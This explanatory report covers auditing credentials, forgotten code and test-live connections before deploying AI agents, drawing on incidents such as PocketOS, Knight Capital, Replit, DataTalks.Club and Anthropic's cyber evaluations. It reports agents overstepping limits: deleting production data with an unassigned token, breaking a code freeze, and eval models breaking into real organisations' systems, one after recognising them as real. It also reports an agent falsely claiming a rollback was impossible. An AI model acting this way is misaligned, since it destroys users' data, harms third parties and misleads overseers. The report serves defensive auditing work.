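| Where is the token? | In a file unrelated to the agent's task | Search the machine |
| Why does it exist? | To add and remove domains | Ask whoever created it |
| What does it permit? | Anything its owner may do, in every workspace | Check the token type or send a test query |
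| What can it destroy? | Production volumes, at once | Read the API documentation |
| What would be left? | A copy three months old | Read the backup documentation and try a restore |
| Does the task need it? | No | Read the mandate |

Someone could give all of these answers without predicting that an agent would try to fix a login problem by deleting a disk. This partly addresses Reason's worry that latent failures are recognised only in hindsight. However, filling in the table is easier for one token already known to matter than for every token on a developer's machine.

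### The faults of customer, platform and agent

PocketOS left a standing credential (one that stays valid for a long time whether or not a task needs it) where an agent could read it, and the company had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. That is believable, and it is a reason to check credentials' permissions before deploying an agent.

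Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours when a person clicked a button, but not when a program made the request. Abdelwahab's blog post also concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make clear which kind to choose, so the easiest choice gave more access than the work required. Support staff sometimes directed users to broader tokens too. In jjao's *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a user whose workspace token had failed learned that the resources needed an account-wide one. The blog post understates Railway's part when it describes the deletion call as a "legacy endpoint" that the agent used to skip safeguards, because it also says that customers' deployment scripts had always relied on the API.

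The agent acted on a guess, used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and broke rules in Crane's project instructions and Cursor's own, both of which restricted destructive commands. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice and that the API and the token system should enforce the limits. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' experiments, where instructions had weak results.

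An audit could have prevented this deletion, because removing the token would have blocked it whatever the model tried. It is less clear whether an employee would have done the same harm. The customer of 13 April deleted the wrong volume through the same call, but had meant to delete a volume. Someone doing routine work in staging would more likely have asked a colleague about the mismatch. The agent's behaviour was therefore a cause, as it may have been with Kiro's misconfigured role at Amazon, but it was the cause PocketOS could least control.

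### What Railway changed afterwards

Within days, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay (*Changelog #0288*) and began delaying the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab claimed in the post that the problem "can't happen moving forward". That is true of the exact call the agent made, but the same loss could still happen in other ways.

In the thread *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer had replaced a production volume on 7 May. According to the reply, the 48 hours cover a deleted volume, but apparently not a wiped one. Railway's guide to backing up PostgreSQL, a widely used database, still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so it recommends exporting the data separately. In another thread, *Volume data loss*, the volume was intact but the tables inside it were empty, and Railway had no automatic snapshot to restore. An agent with a database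 password can empty tables without using Railway's API.

Railway also made access for agents easier and safer. It now offers a connection for agents in which the user signs in through a browser, chooses the workspaces and projects to share, and leaves no token on disk. The connection has a fixed set of tools, which limits the actions an agent can take. Abdelwahab's post says an agent cannot "go rogue" with these tools, but it can still apply a permitted action to the wrong target. Since September 2026, a command-line version has connected agents through the user's existing login, according to Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026).

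### How many credentials a search may find

GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) suggests that old credentials often stay valid, since 64% of the leaked secrets that were valid in 2022 still hadn't been revoked in 2026. It also found that internal code repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain a leak, so an organisation that checks only its public code leaves out the repositories where leaks are more likely. GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked secrets, which gives it an interest in reporting large numbers.

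GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million new secrets leaked in public code on GitHub in 2025, up from about 21 million in 2024, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). With agents, secrets can also sit unnoticed in the configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked. Popular set-up guides often recommend putting keys directly into these files. GitGuardian also found that 14% of the secrets were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which usually contain a password.

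Only about 9% of the MCP secrets were valid, so a search may find many invalid keys for each valid one. An auditor should test which keys work before listing what they permit.

Static keys are common partly because many tools require them. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside services. Of these, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password.

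In 2025, attackers automated this search through malicious versions of the software package Nx, which used AI tools installed on developers' machines to look for secrets. According to Ganesan's summary, they collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. An organisation can run the same kind of search first, as one healthcare technology company did.

### An audit of nine machines

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a company that ran nine agents, each on its own virtual machine. On 11 March 2026, another agent with remote access to all nine machines searched their shell start-up files, command histories, configuration files and project folders, and checked who could read each file that held credentials.

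The audit found four high-severity problems on three machines. The start-up file on one machine passed 12 credentials, including a GitHub token and keys for Amazon's AI service, to every program the user started. On that machine and a second one, any user or process could read the agent's credentials file. A third machine's start-up file exposed another key for the Amazon service. The audit agent fixed all four problems the same day. Four medium-severity findings, about credentials scattered through project folders on two of these machines, stayed open. The other six machines had nothing above low severity.

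The company had issued a hardened machine image in February and a second one two days before the audit. The February image already restricted who could read certain credential files. Some machines may not yet have been running the newer images, but the result is still a reason to search the machines themselves rather than trust the standard they are supposed to meet.

The audit covered where credentials were stored much better than what an agent could do with them. A machine counted as clean if its credentials were stored tidily, but its agent might still have held a key that could delete a patient database. Some of the fixes also protected less than they seem to. Making a file readable only by its owner keeps out other users, but an agent that runs as the owner can still read it. The repair removed keys from start-up files but saved backups of those files, which could still contain the keys.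 Deleting a key from a file also doesn't stop it from working, and Maiti doesn't report that the company replaced the exposed keys.

The company's target design goes further by adding a credential proxy, a separate program on the same machine. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. The agent never sees the key, so it can't copy it, and the proxy can block requests to destinations that are not on a list. But hiding the key doesn't limit what it permits, so if the proxy forwards a deletion that the key allows, the data is still lost.

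The audit agent was also a risk, because anyone who took it over would gain access to all nine machines. Maiti, a security executive, suggests using scanners that are not agents, or separating the right to search from the right to make repairs. The findings come from Maiti's own deployment, and no outsider checked them. They are one example of what such a search turns up and don't indicate how common the faults are elsewhere.

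### When the official permission list is wrong

A credential may reach more than the platform's page of staff permissions shows. On Railway, administrators of larger customers can sort staff into groups and choose which projects each group can open, so the page might show that only the finance team can reach the billing project. But a workspace token belongs to no person and so to no group. Railway's *Access groups* explains that such a token reaches every project in the workspace, whether or not the groups are switched on, and advises customers to treat it like administrator access.

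Until November 2026, administrators could not see all of these tokens. According to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026), only the person who had created a workspace token could view or revoke it. An auditor would have had to ask every member of staff about their tokens, and could not have asked those who had left.

A credential's rights can also grow after its creation. For years, Google told developers that the keys they used for services such as Maps were not secret and could appear in the code of a public web page. When somebody later switched on Google's Gemini AI service in the same project, existing keys could start to work for Gemini too, without notice. Leon found 2,863 live keys of this kind, some of them Google's own, in a scan of archived web pages (*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*). Anyone who held such a key could read files uploaded to Gemini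 or run up charges. From June 2026, Gemini rejected keys without restrictions, and Google planned to end support for the old type of key by September, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). An inventory made before a project adopted Gemini would have become outdated once existing keys gained access to it.

Other systems may accept a credential for more than its stated purpose, even when that purpose is recorded accurately. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway itself in October 2026. The attackers escaped from a build, the process that turns a customer's code into a running application, and read a credential that Railway's build servers used. Railway had intended it only for finishing builds, but an internal scheduling system accepted it as proof of a trusted client, which let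 the attackers read stored data from other builds. They also used it to copy Railway's source code, which helped them find further weaknesses. They eventually decrypted stored settings, which often include passwords and keys, from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

No permission list would have included that scheduling system, because nobody had meant to grant access to it. To find such a gap, an auditor has to try the credential on the systems the machine can reach and see which ones accept it. Read-only requests are enough, and the auditor should tell the systems' owners about the test beforehand.

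### Choosing what to leave the agent

Once the excess credentials are gone, the organisation has to decide whose identity the agent uses, how long its access lasts and whether it may write as well as read.

Running an agent under the user's own identity takes almost no work. Railway's page for coding agents shows a one-command set-up that ends with the agent "signed in as you". But the agent can then do everything the user can, and logs may not distinguish its actions from the user's. A dedicated identity with narrow rights solves both problems. Somebody must create it, request access for it in each system and close it when the agent is no longer used, and each new task may have to wait for an administrator. Microsoft warns of orphaned agents, whose owners have left and which nobody maintains, so every dedicated identity needs a named owner. The extra work is worth it for an agent that can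 change live systems, but may not be for one that only reads public documents.

Short-lived credentials mainly help when a credential is stolen or forgotten. In the October attack, Railway revoked the stolen credential about ten hours after the escape from the build. A token valid for one hour would have shortened that period unless the attackers could fetch another from the same machine. At PocketOS, the same limit would have meant that the token Crane had made for an earlier domain change expired long before the agent found it. It would have done little if the agent had held a valid token, since the deletion took nine seconds.

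An auditor should also check how an application renews its access. Applications that connect to Railway through OAuth receive access tokens that last one hour, according to Railway's *Login and tokens*. They can also receive refresh tokens, which let them get new access tokens without another sign-in, according to Railway's *Scopes and user consent*. A refresh token stored on disk is therefore in practice a standing credential, even though each access token expires.

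The main work in adopting short-lived access is setting up a system to issue and renew it, because without one a long job fails when its token expires. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, the software company held a security week for all its engineers after an attack in 2026, then spent a month on improvements that included a token broker, a service that hands out tokens on request. That work covered the whole company and much besides tokens, so preparing for a single agent should take far less.

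Read-only access would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. It also blocks useful work, and the resulting delay depends on how often tasks need to write. If an agent does 40 tasks a day, one in 20 has to change live data, and a person takes 20 minutes to make each change, the tasks wait for a total of 40 minutes a day. Less time is lost if the agent can work on something else in the meantime. That delay is minor compared with losing a production database. If half the tasks have to write, the waiting comes to nearly seven hours, and staff will be tempted to give the agent a full-access token. An agent with read-only access can also still leak whatever it can read, including any passwords stored in the data.

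Not every platform offers narrowly scoped tokens. Supabase, another database host, made them generally available in October 2026. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) describes tokens that cover selected projects, grant read or write access separately for each function, and expire within a year. When a request fails, the reply lists the missing permissions, so staff can add only what the task needs. They must create a new token each time because existing tokens can't be edited. Signing in through a browser still creates a token for the whole account, so developers who use this familiar method bypass the narrower limits.

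Datta (2026) points out in *Railway's security incident* that Prisma, which also hosts databases, has no read-only option for its connection strings. Where a platform can't limit what a credential allows, the organisation can keep it off the agent's machine and have a person do the few tasks that need it, or route the agent's requests through a proxy that forwards only approved ones.

The auditor can start from activity logs to find permissions that nobody uses. Microsoft publishes ready-made searches for agents that have been idle for 30 days and for actions that no agent uses. A job that runs once a quarter may not appear in a month of logs, so it is safer to suspend an unused permission before deleting it. Replacing a credential does not always disable the old one. On Prisma, creating a new connection string leaves the old one working, so a team that has updated its settings may wrongly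 believe that a leaked password no longer works. The auditor should try every retired credential and cross it off only when the system rejects it.

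## Finding old code, switches and interfaces that still work

An agent with few credentials can still call any function those credentials allow, including functions that staff stopped using years ago. Dead code is code that can still run but that nobody is meant to use any more. Programmers often leave it in place because removing it takes time and seems to bring no benefit. The best-documented example involved no AI. In 2012, a function that the American trading firm Knight Capital had not used for nine years caused the firm a huge loss in less than an hour.

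### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to stock exchanges. Power Peg, an old function of the router, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped further child orders once the customer's order was complete.

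Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, where it could still run. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. It didn't retest Power Peg after the move, so nobody found out that Power Peg would now keep sending child orders after an order was complete.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a setting on an order that determines which code handles it. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No written procedure required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

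At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. Staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so the reused flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders rapidly, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. The router kept trading while staff searched for the cause. They looked through eight sets of software before finding it, according to two people who spoke to Bloomberg News. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders were still arriving with the flag, so those servers began running Power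 Peg too.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million completed trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. This left Knight with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion sold short, which cost it more than $460 million.

That is an average of about $10.2 million a minute, though Knight did not lose the money at an even rate, because the total depended on the prices at which it later closed the positions. In the earlier formula for losses, the figures are about $115 per execution, 89,000 executions a minute and 45 minutes. A single execution did little damage, so stopping the router sooner would have saved most of the money.

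### Four faults that had to coincide

The table shows what would probably have happened on 1 August if one fault had been absent and the others had remained. The outcomes are inferences from the SEC's findings, since nobody has published a rerun of the router.

| Fault | Dormant since | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Power Peg still on the servers | 2003 | The eighth server has no old function to run |
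| Counter moved without a retest | 2005 | Power Peg runs but stops when each order is complete |
| Flag reused for a new purpose | July 2012 | The new orders do not start Power Peg |
| Update missing from one server | July 2012 | All eight servers run the new code |

Power Peg by itself caused no harm for nine years, nor did the misplaced counter for seven. The reused flag worked properly on the seven updated servers. If the flag had been new, the missed update would probably have caused an ordinary bug in which some orders did not get their new treatment. The runaway trading required all four faults and customer orders that carried the flag. The unread emails and the attempted fix made the loss larger but did not start the trading.

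Rolling back a bad release is usually sensible, but at Knight it restored the old code while the new orders kept coming. An auditor reviewing a rollback plan should therefore ask what the old version would do with current data.

Knight was right to try to delete Power Peg, but it made the mistake of reusing the function's flag in the same release. Any server that missed the release would still have the old function and would receive orders that started it. Knight could have deleted Power Peg first, confirmed the deletion on all eight servers, and only then reused the flag. A server that missed the later release would have had no Power Peg to run.

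### What hindsight hides

John Allspaw, an engineer who works on large websites, warned against using the SEC's account in this way. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a post on the blog Kitchen Soap, he argued that the order is a legal document that compares Knight's conduct with a rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the order does not explain why Knight's staff acted as they did. A list of what people failed to do describes events that never happened, and each omission looks obvious once the outcome is known. Allspaw asked whether Knight's precautions would seem as careless if the same mistakes had cost it $1,000, and whether readers could list every active and inactive path through their own code.

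An undated retelling, *The Knight Capital Disaster*, gives some of the missing reasons. It is based on second- or third-hand accounts from insiders and differs from the order on some details, such as the number of servers. According to this account, programmers reused the flag because the message format had no room for another. When the 2005 changes broke Power Peg's tests, they deleted the tests because nobody used the function. The technician ran a script that skipped a server down for maintenance but still reported success. Knight also tested the new code on a live server, but chose one that had received the update. If this is roughly right, competent people made a series of reasonable decisions, and similar teams are probably making them now.

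However, some of the omissions were visible beforehand. A reader of Allspaw's post replied that the SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 already required brokers to put risk controls where orders leave for the market. Allspaw answered that the rule leaves much open, such as what counts as an "appropriate" limit. Richard Cook, whose essay on complex systems appeared earlier, commented that he doubted any investigation can avoid hindsight, because experiments show that knowing an outcome biases people even after they are warned about the bias.

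An auditor may find hundreds of faults, with no outcome yet to show which ones matter. Just 100 faults can form about 3.9 million combinations of four, too many to examine. But a combination does harm only if all its parts are present, so removing one fault disables every combination that includes it. Deleting Power Peg in 2004 would have prevented the 2012 loss, even if nobody had foreseen the counter, the flag or the missed server.

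The auditor can therefore rank old functions by facts available today: whether the function can still run on a live system, whether the agent could reach it, the most it could do, and whether anybody needs it. In June 2012, Power Peg could run on servers connected to the stock market and send orders there, and nobody had needed it for nine years. These criteria also rely partly on hindsight, because they come from the Knight case. They will pick out many functions that would never have caused trouble, which is acceptable if removing them takes little work.

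Knight's own reviews mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The reviewers never considered whether Knight needed controls on unused code. When the SEC announced its settlement with Knight, which included a $12 million penalty, SEC official Daniel Hawke advised brokers to ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

### How an agent finds what staff have forgotten

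Staff mostly learn about a system from colleagues and from their own routine. When a function falls out of use, new employees never hear of it, and after a few years nobody may remember that it exists. An agent has no such routine, so when it is given an unfamiliar task, it searches the code and documentation for something that will do it, and finds old functions along with new ones.

Suppose an agent has to cancel 40 duplicate invoices. Staff cancel invoices on a web page that requires a manager's approval. The code also contains a function that cancels invoices in bulk without approval. A programmer wrote it years ago for a single data transfer, and no current employee knows about it, but the agent finds it by searching for the word "cancel". The function looks like the better tool for the job, and nothing in its code shows that people stopped using it.

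An old function often lacks the checks that staff are used to. At PocketOS, for example, the agent's deletion call had none of the delay that Railway's dashboard applied. Varma's blog post *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (2013) disputed the SEC's view that Knight's router needed its own checks on orders, since other systems had already checked them. It compared this to making every routine in a program verify the customer's password again. That argument is fair for code that only other code can call, but an agent that can run commands may be able to call an inner function directly and bypass the checks in front of it. The auditor should therefore find out which checks still apply to a direct call.

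Agents can also use old interfaces they learned in training. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites a finding that 37.4% of the interface calls written by GPT-3.5 were to deprecated interfaces, which their makers advise against using. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models descriptions of recent changes to software libraries and asked for code that followed them. Of the examples that adopted the change, only 43% ran, or 66% when the models also had the full documentation. Both results come from older models, and current ones probably do better. The problem is also limited to public software, since a company's private code is unlikely to be in a model's training data.

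The search has become cheap, as a case at the consultancy McKinsey shows. In February 2026, the security start-up CodeWall pointed an agent at the firm's internal chatbot, Lilli. The agent found 22 interfaces that required no login, one of which let a visitor inject commands into the database. The attack took two hours and $20 of computing, CodeWall's founder told The Stack. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the agent had found publicly exposed interface documentation. According to CodeWall's timeline (2026), McKinsey closed the open interfaces the day after CodeWall's first email, blocked the public documentation and took a development environment offline.

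McKinsey said an outside investigation had found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. CodeWall did not publish the exact commands, so outsiders can't confirm how far the agent got. CodeWall had built its agent to look for weaknesses, whereas an agent that handles invoices only tries to finish its task. But an invoice agent can read the same documentation, and it usually starts with a valid login.

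### Listing what can still run

Two large companies have published methods for finding dead code automatically. The companies wanted to reduce maintenance work, but an auditor can use the same methods.

Google logs each run of its internal programs. Norman (2023) describes Sensenmann, a system that combines these logs with a map of which programs depend on which libraries. It marks recently used programs and everything they need as alive, and proposes deleting the rest. Sensenmann submits more than 1,000 such proposals a week and has removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code. It does not count test runs as use, because automatic tests keep running old code that nothing else calls, and counting them would keep that code marked as alive indefinitely.

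Auditors also need logs to tell whether functions that programs reach indirectly are still used. Meta (2023) gives the example of a web server with a table that links each address, such as "/photos/", to a function. An auditor can see from the code that the function could run, but needs the traffic logs to see whether anybody still visits the address. An address that gets no visits but still works belongs on the auditor's list, because an agent could request it.

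The official documentation is a poor place to begin. *APISENSOR* (2026) describes a tool that discovers interfaces from recorded traffic. On Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications, the tool found interfaces in regular use that the documentation did not mention or described only indirectly. But traffic records can't reveal an interface that nobody has called. The auditor therefore needs three lists, taken from the documentation, the traffic and the code itself, and should examine most closely whatever appears only in the code.

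The records should cover at least a year, to catch jobs that rarely run. Searching error logs and automatic emails for the names of retired products and features also helps. At Knight, such a search on the morning of 1 August would have found "Power Peg" in messages from a live system. It would not have relied on anyone noticing those messages among all the others, which Allspaw thought was unrealistic to expect.

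The agent's own tools belong on the list too. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) describes "dead experimental code" in agent systems, meaning agents and tools that stay in place after developers have finished testing them. An agent may still be able to choose a tool that someone connected for a trial.

### Checking switches and versions

Switches like Knight's flag are now common. Programmers use feature flags, also called toggles, to turn on new functions for some users or turn off faulty ones. They are supposed to remove the flags later, but often don't. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications, developers added 603 flags and removed 448 over about eight and a half years (Tërnava, 2026, *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*). The delivery company DoorDash has more than 56,000 flags and creates about 2,300 a month (Chandratre and Datar,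 2026, *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*).

DoorDash treats a flag as stale if nobody has changed it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, and it is neither archived nor on a list of exceptions. In May 2026, 1,659 flags met this definition. This test finds abandoned switches well but is poor at finding a switch with two meanings. Knight repurposed its flag in July 2012, so the test would have missed it.

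To find reused flags, the auditor can search the code's history for each flag's name or position and see whether it ever controlled something else. If the insiders are right that Knight's message format was full, the auditor should start where names or positions are scarce. For each reused flag, the auditor should check whether any running program still gives it the old meaning. The check has to include the live settings, because the value in use may differ from the default in the code. DoorDash's clean-up system looks up the live value for this reason.

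Comparing versions is simpler. A script can compute a digital fingerprint of the program running on each server and report any differences. The auditor should not rely on the installation tool's report, which at Knight may have shown no problems. The list of servers should come from a separate source, such as the network or the cloud provider's bill. It should include machines that were switched off during the last update, as well as backup servers and old copies kept for emergencies, because somebody may start them later.

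### Deleting instead of documenting

The easiest response to finding an unused function is to add a note that nobody should use it, but the note makes the function easier to find and gives an agent only an instruction. Instructions were among the weaker defences in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Notes also go out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) cites a study of the files in which developers give coding agents standing instructions. In 23% of 356 projects, these files contained references to code that might no longer be valid. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found, with two agents and 40 projects, that when a file specified one way of reporting progress and the existing code used another, agents usually followed the file. Adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence over documentation led them to follow the code in nine out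 of ten choices. That sentence is worth adding, but it would not stop agents from following dead code, which is existing code too. Whoever deletes a function should also delete the instructions that mention it.

DoorDash estimates that an engineer needs one to two hours to remove a stale flag by hand, so its backlog of 1,659 would take roughly 1,700 to 3,300 hours. The company now has agents do most of the work. An engineer confirms which behaviour to keep, an agent edits a separate copy of the code and runs the tests, and engineers review the result. Of 50 flags, the agents removed 45 to the engineers' satisfaction, 14 of them after a revision, at an average of $4.79 and 13.8 minutes each. If the rest resemble these 50, clearing the whole backlog would cost about $8,000, plus the engineers' time.

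In the five failed cases, the agents had removed most of the dead code but missed one or two functions in a long chain. Chandratre and Datar, who work at DoorDash, saw no new bugs in any of the 50 cases. A partial removal can leave code that still runs, so the auditor should try to call the deleted function and confirm that the call fails.

Deletion can also remove code that somebody needs. Meta's system has deleted more than 100 million lines, and some of its mistaken deletions reached live products. Before deleting a function, Meta now also searches all its code for the function's name as plain text, and accepts that this leaves some dead code in place. A smaller organisation can switch a function off for a while before deleting it, as with an unused permission. If someone needs the code later, it can be restored from the version history.

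Some unused code has to stay, such as a procedure for recovering from a disaster. Varma thought Knight's biggest failure was changing the counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, and argued that testing should be mandatory for any code left in a system, even if nobody uses it. The organisation can also put such code behind a permission that the agent lacks. It has to restrict the agent's access to a supplier's old interfaces in the same way, because it can't delete those itself.

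### Where the comparison with Knight fails

Knight's router followed fixed rules, so it would have done the same thing every time given the same code and flag. One flagged test order on the eighth server would therefore almost certainly have revealed the fault.

Testing whether an old function still runs takes one call, but testing whether an agent will use it is slow and inconclusive, because the agent's decision can change from run to run. Wang and colleagues calculate that if an agent causes no harm in 15 sessions, its true rate of harm in that situation could still be as high as about 20%. After 30 clean sessions, the upper limit is about 11%.

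With an agent, fewer faults may also have to coincide to cause a failure. The router could reach Power Peg only because the flag had a second meaning and one server had missed its update. An agent with permission to send orders could have found Power Peg in the code and called it by name. If it had, the old function and its misplaced counter would have been enough to cause the failure.

The difference can also help the organisation. The router could not question an order, whereas the two commercial coding agents in the Replit reconstruction stopped and asked before they ran the dangerous tests. The router made nearly 1,500 trades a second, and agents are much slower unless they start a program that runs at that speed.

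Knight's own faults explain its whole loss because the router made no judgements, but when an agent calls a forgotten function, the model's choice to call it is also part of the cause.

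## Checking that test systems are cut off from live ones

Mistakes in a test system are supposed to be harmless, so organisations often give an agent more freedom there than in a live one. They may switch off approval prompts or tell the agent that it can delete anything. If the test system is still connected to the live one, the agent has the same freedom over real data. An auditor therefore has to find out whether the two are separate, and asking the people who run them isn't enough.

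### How test and live systems stay connected

The simplest connection between test and live systems is a shared database. One database is less work than two while an application is small, and the two systems can easily still be sharing it after real customers arrive.

Configuration files can also connect test systems to live ones. A program usually reads its database's address and password from such a file. If a developer copies the file from a live system to a test system, the test program uses the live database until somebody edits the copy. Prisma, which sells database tools, describes a request about a single field that ended with 87 tables deleted because the configuration file pointed at live data.

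Old infrastructure records can have the same effect. Many teams manage cloud systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file. If that file is missing, out of date or shared between test and live systems, a command meant for one can act on the other.

Finally, a test machine may have a network route to the internet or to internal systems simply because nobody checked whether it did.

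Live data can also end up in the test system. In *Smart AI Agents and Data Security*, database specialist Steve Jones (way0utwest, 2026) asks how likely an agent is to find live data in a less secure test system, or an unprotected backup that it can restore. Leaking such a copy would expose real customers' data, even though deleting it would do little harm.

### Replit's deletion during a code freeze

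Replit runs a platform where people build and publish applications by describing them to an agent. On 18 July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, posted that Replit had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze. The agent claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked, according to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces.

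Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted live data, which he said "should never be possible". In a later announcement, quoted by PulseAugur, Replit explained that its applications had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data. This design let the agent reach the live records without having to get around any barrier.

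The agent was at fault for breaking the code freeze, but the freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr concluded afterwards that critical systems need deployment controls an agent can't bypass, and called isolating environments "non-negotiable". A separate live database would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did. A customer could have found the shared database with a simple test, but only Replit could change the design.

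Replit began separating the databases within days, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes an early version. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. It can still change the structure of the development database, such as by deleting a column, and the same change reaches the live database when the user publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. But if a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the data in it is lost. An auditor should list intended connections between test and live systems, like this one, as well as accidental ones, because a user who approves changes in a hurry can let a mistake through.

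Some customers wanted the old arrangement back. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user called the separation "a little annoying", and others suggested pointing the live application at the development database. Test and live systems that were properly separated at launch may therefore no longer be separate a year later.

### The deletion at DataTalks.Club

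DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the loss of its live systems in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. Claude Code advised him to keep that site separate from the course platform, but he added it to the Terraform project that already ran the platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

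Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and planned to create everything again. He said in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He was running the agent without permission checks, so it had started creating them before he could stop it.

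Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates and leave production alone. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer as an archive. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, replacing the record of the duplicates with the record of the live platform, and Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then suggested that destroying everything in the record with one command would be simpler than deleting items one by one, and he let it go ahead. With the earlier record, that command would have removed only duplicates.

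The command destroyed the platform's servers, network and database, which held two and a half years of student work. The automatic snapshots disappeared with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get their help, he had to upgrade his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill.

A small set-up mistake on a new laptop triggered the deletion (Fortune, 2026), but older decisions made that mistake dangerous. The test and live versions of the course platform shared one state file, so a single command covered both. If the new site had been a separate Terraform project, as the agent had advised, it would have started with an empty state file anyway, and the missing file would not have mattered that evening.

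Grigorev blames himself rather than the agent, but he said he would not have unpacked the live record into that folder and then run the command if he had been working by hand, because he knew what the command would do. If so, a person with the same access and task would probably not have caused the same loss. The agent contributed by proposing to delete everything in the record without checking what it covered. An audit could still have prevented the loss by finding the shared record, the missing deletion protection and the snapshots tied to the database.

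He has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and started keeping backups that neither Terraform nor the database controls. Every night, a script restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can be read. This tests the backups well, but each restored copy contains live data and needs the same protection as the original.

### Anthropic's models on the real internet

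To test how well its models can hack, Anthropic has them retrieve a secret from a simulated network, an exercise known as capture the flag. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the live systems of three real organisations in six of those runs.

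Irregular, a security company, built these tests. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and to a misconfiguration that neither company noticed. The models got into the three organisations' systems through basic flaws, such as weak passwords and services that required no login. At first, Anthropic could contact only two of the organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

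| Model | Runs | Consequences | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's credentials | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
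| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in how the models themselves behave. It noted that the models were doing what the exercise asked while acting on false information about where they were.

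Anthropic revised that view in September 2026 after finding a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, so Anthropic did not have a complete list of its open connections even while investigating this fault. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

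Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now describes their behaviour as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve the task even when that could cause harm.

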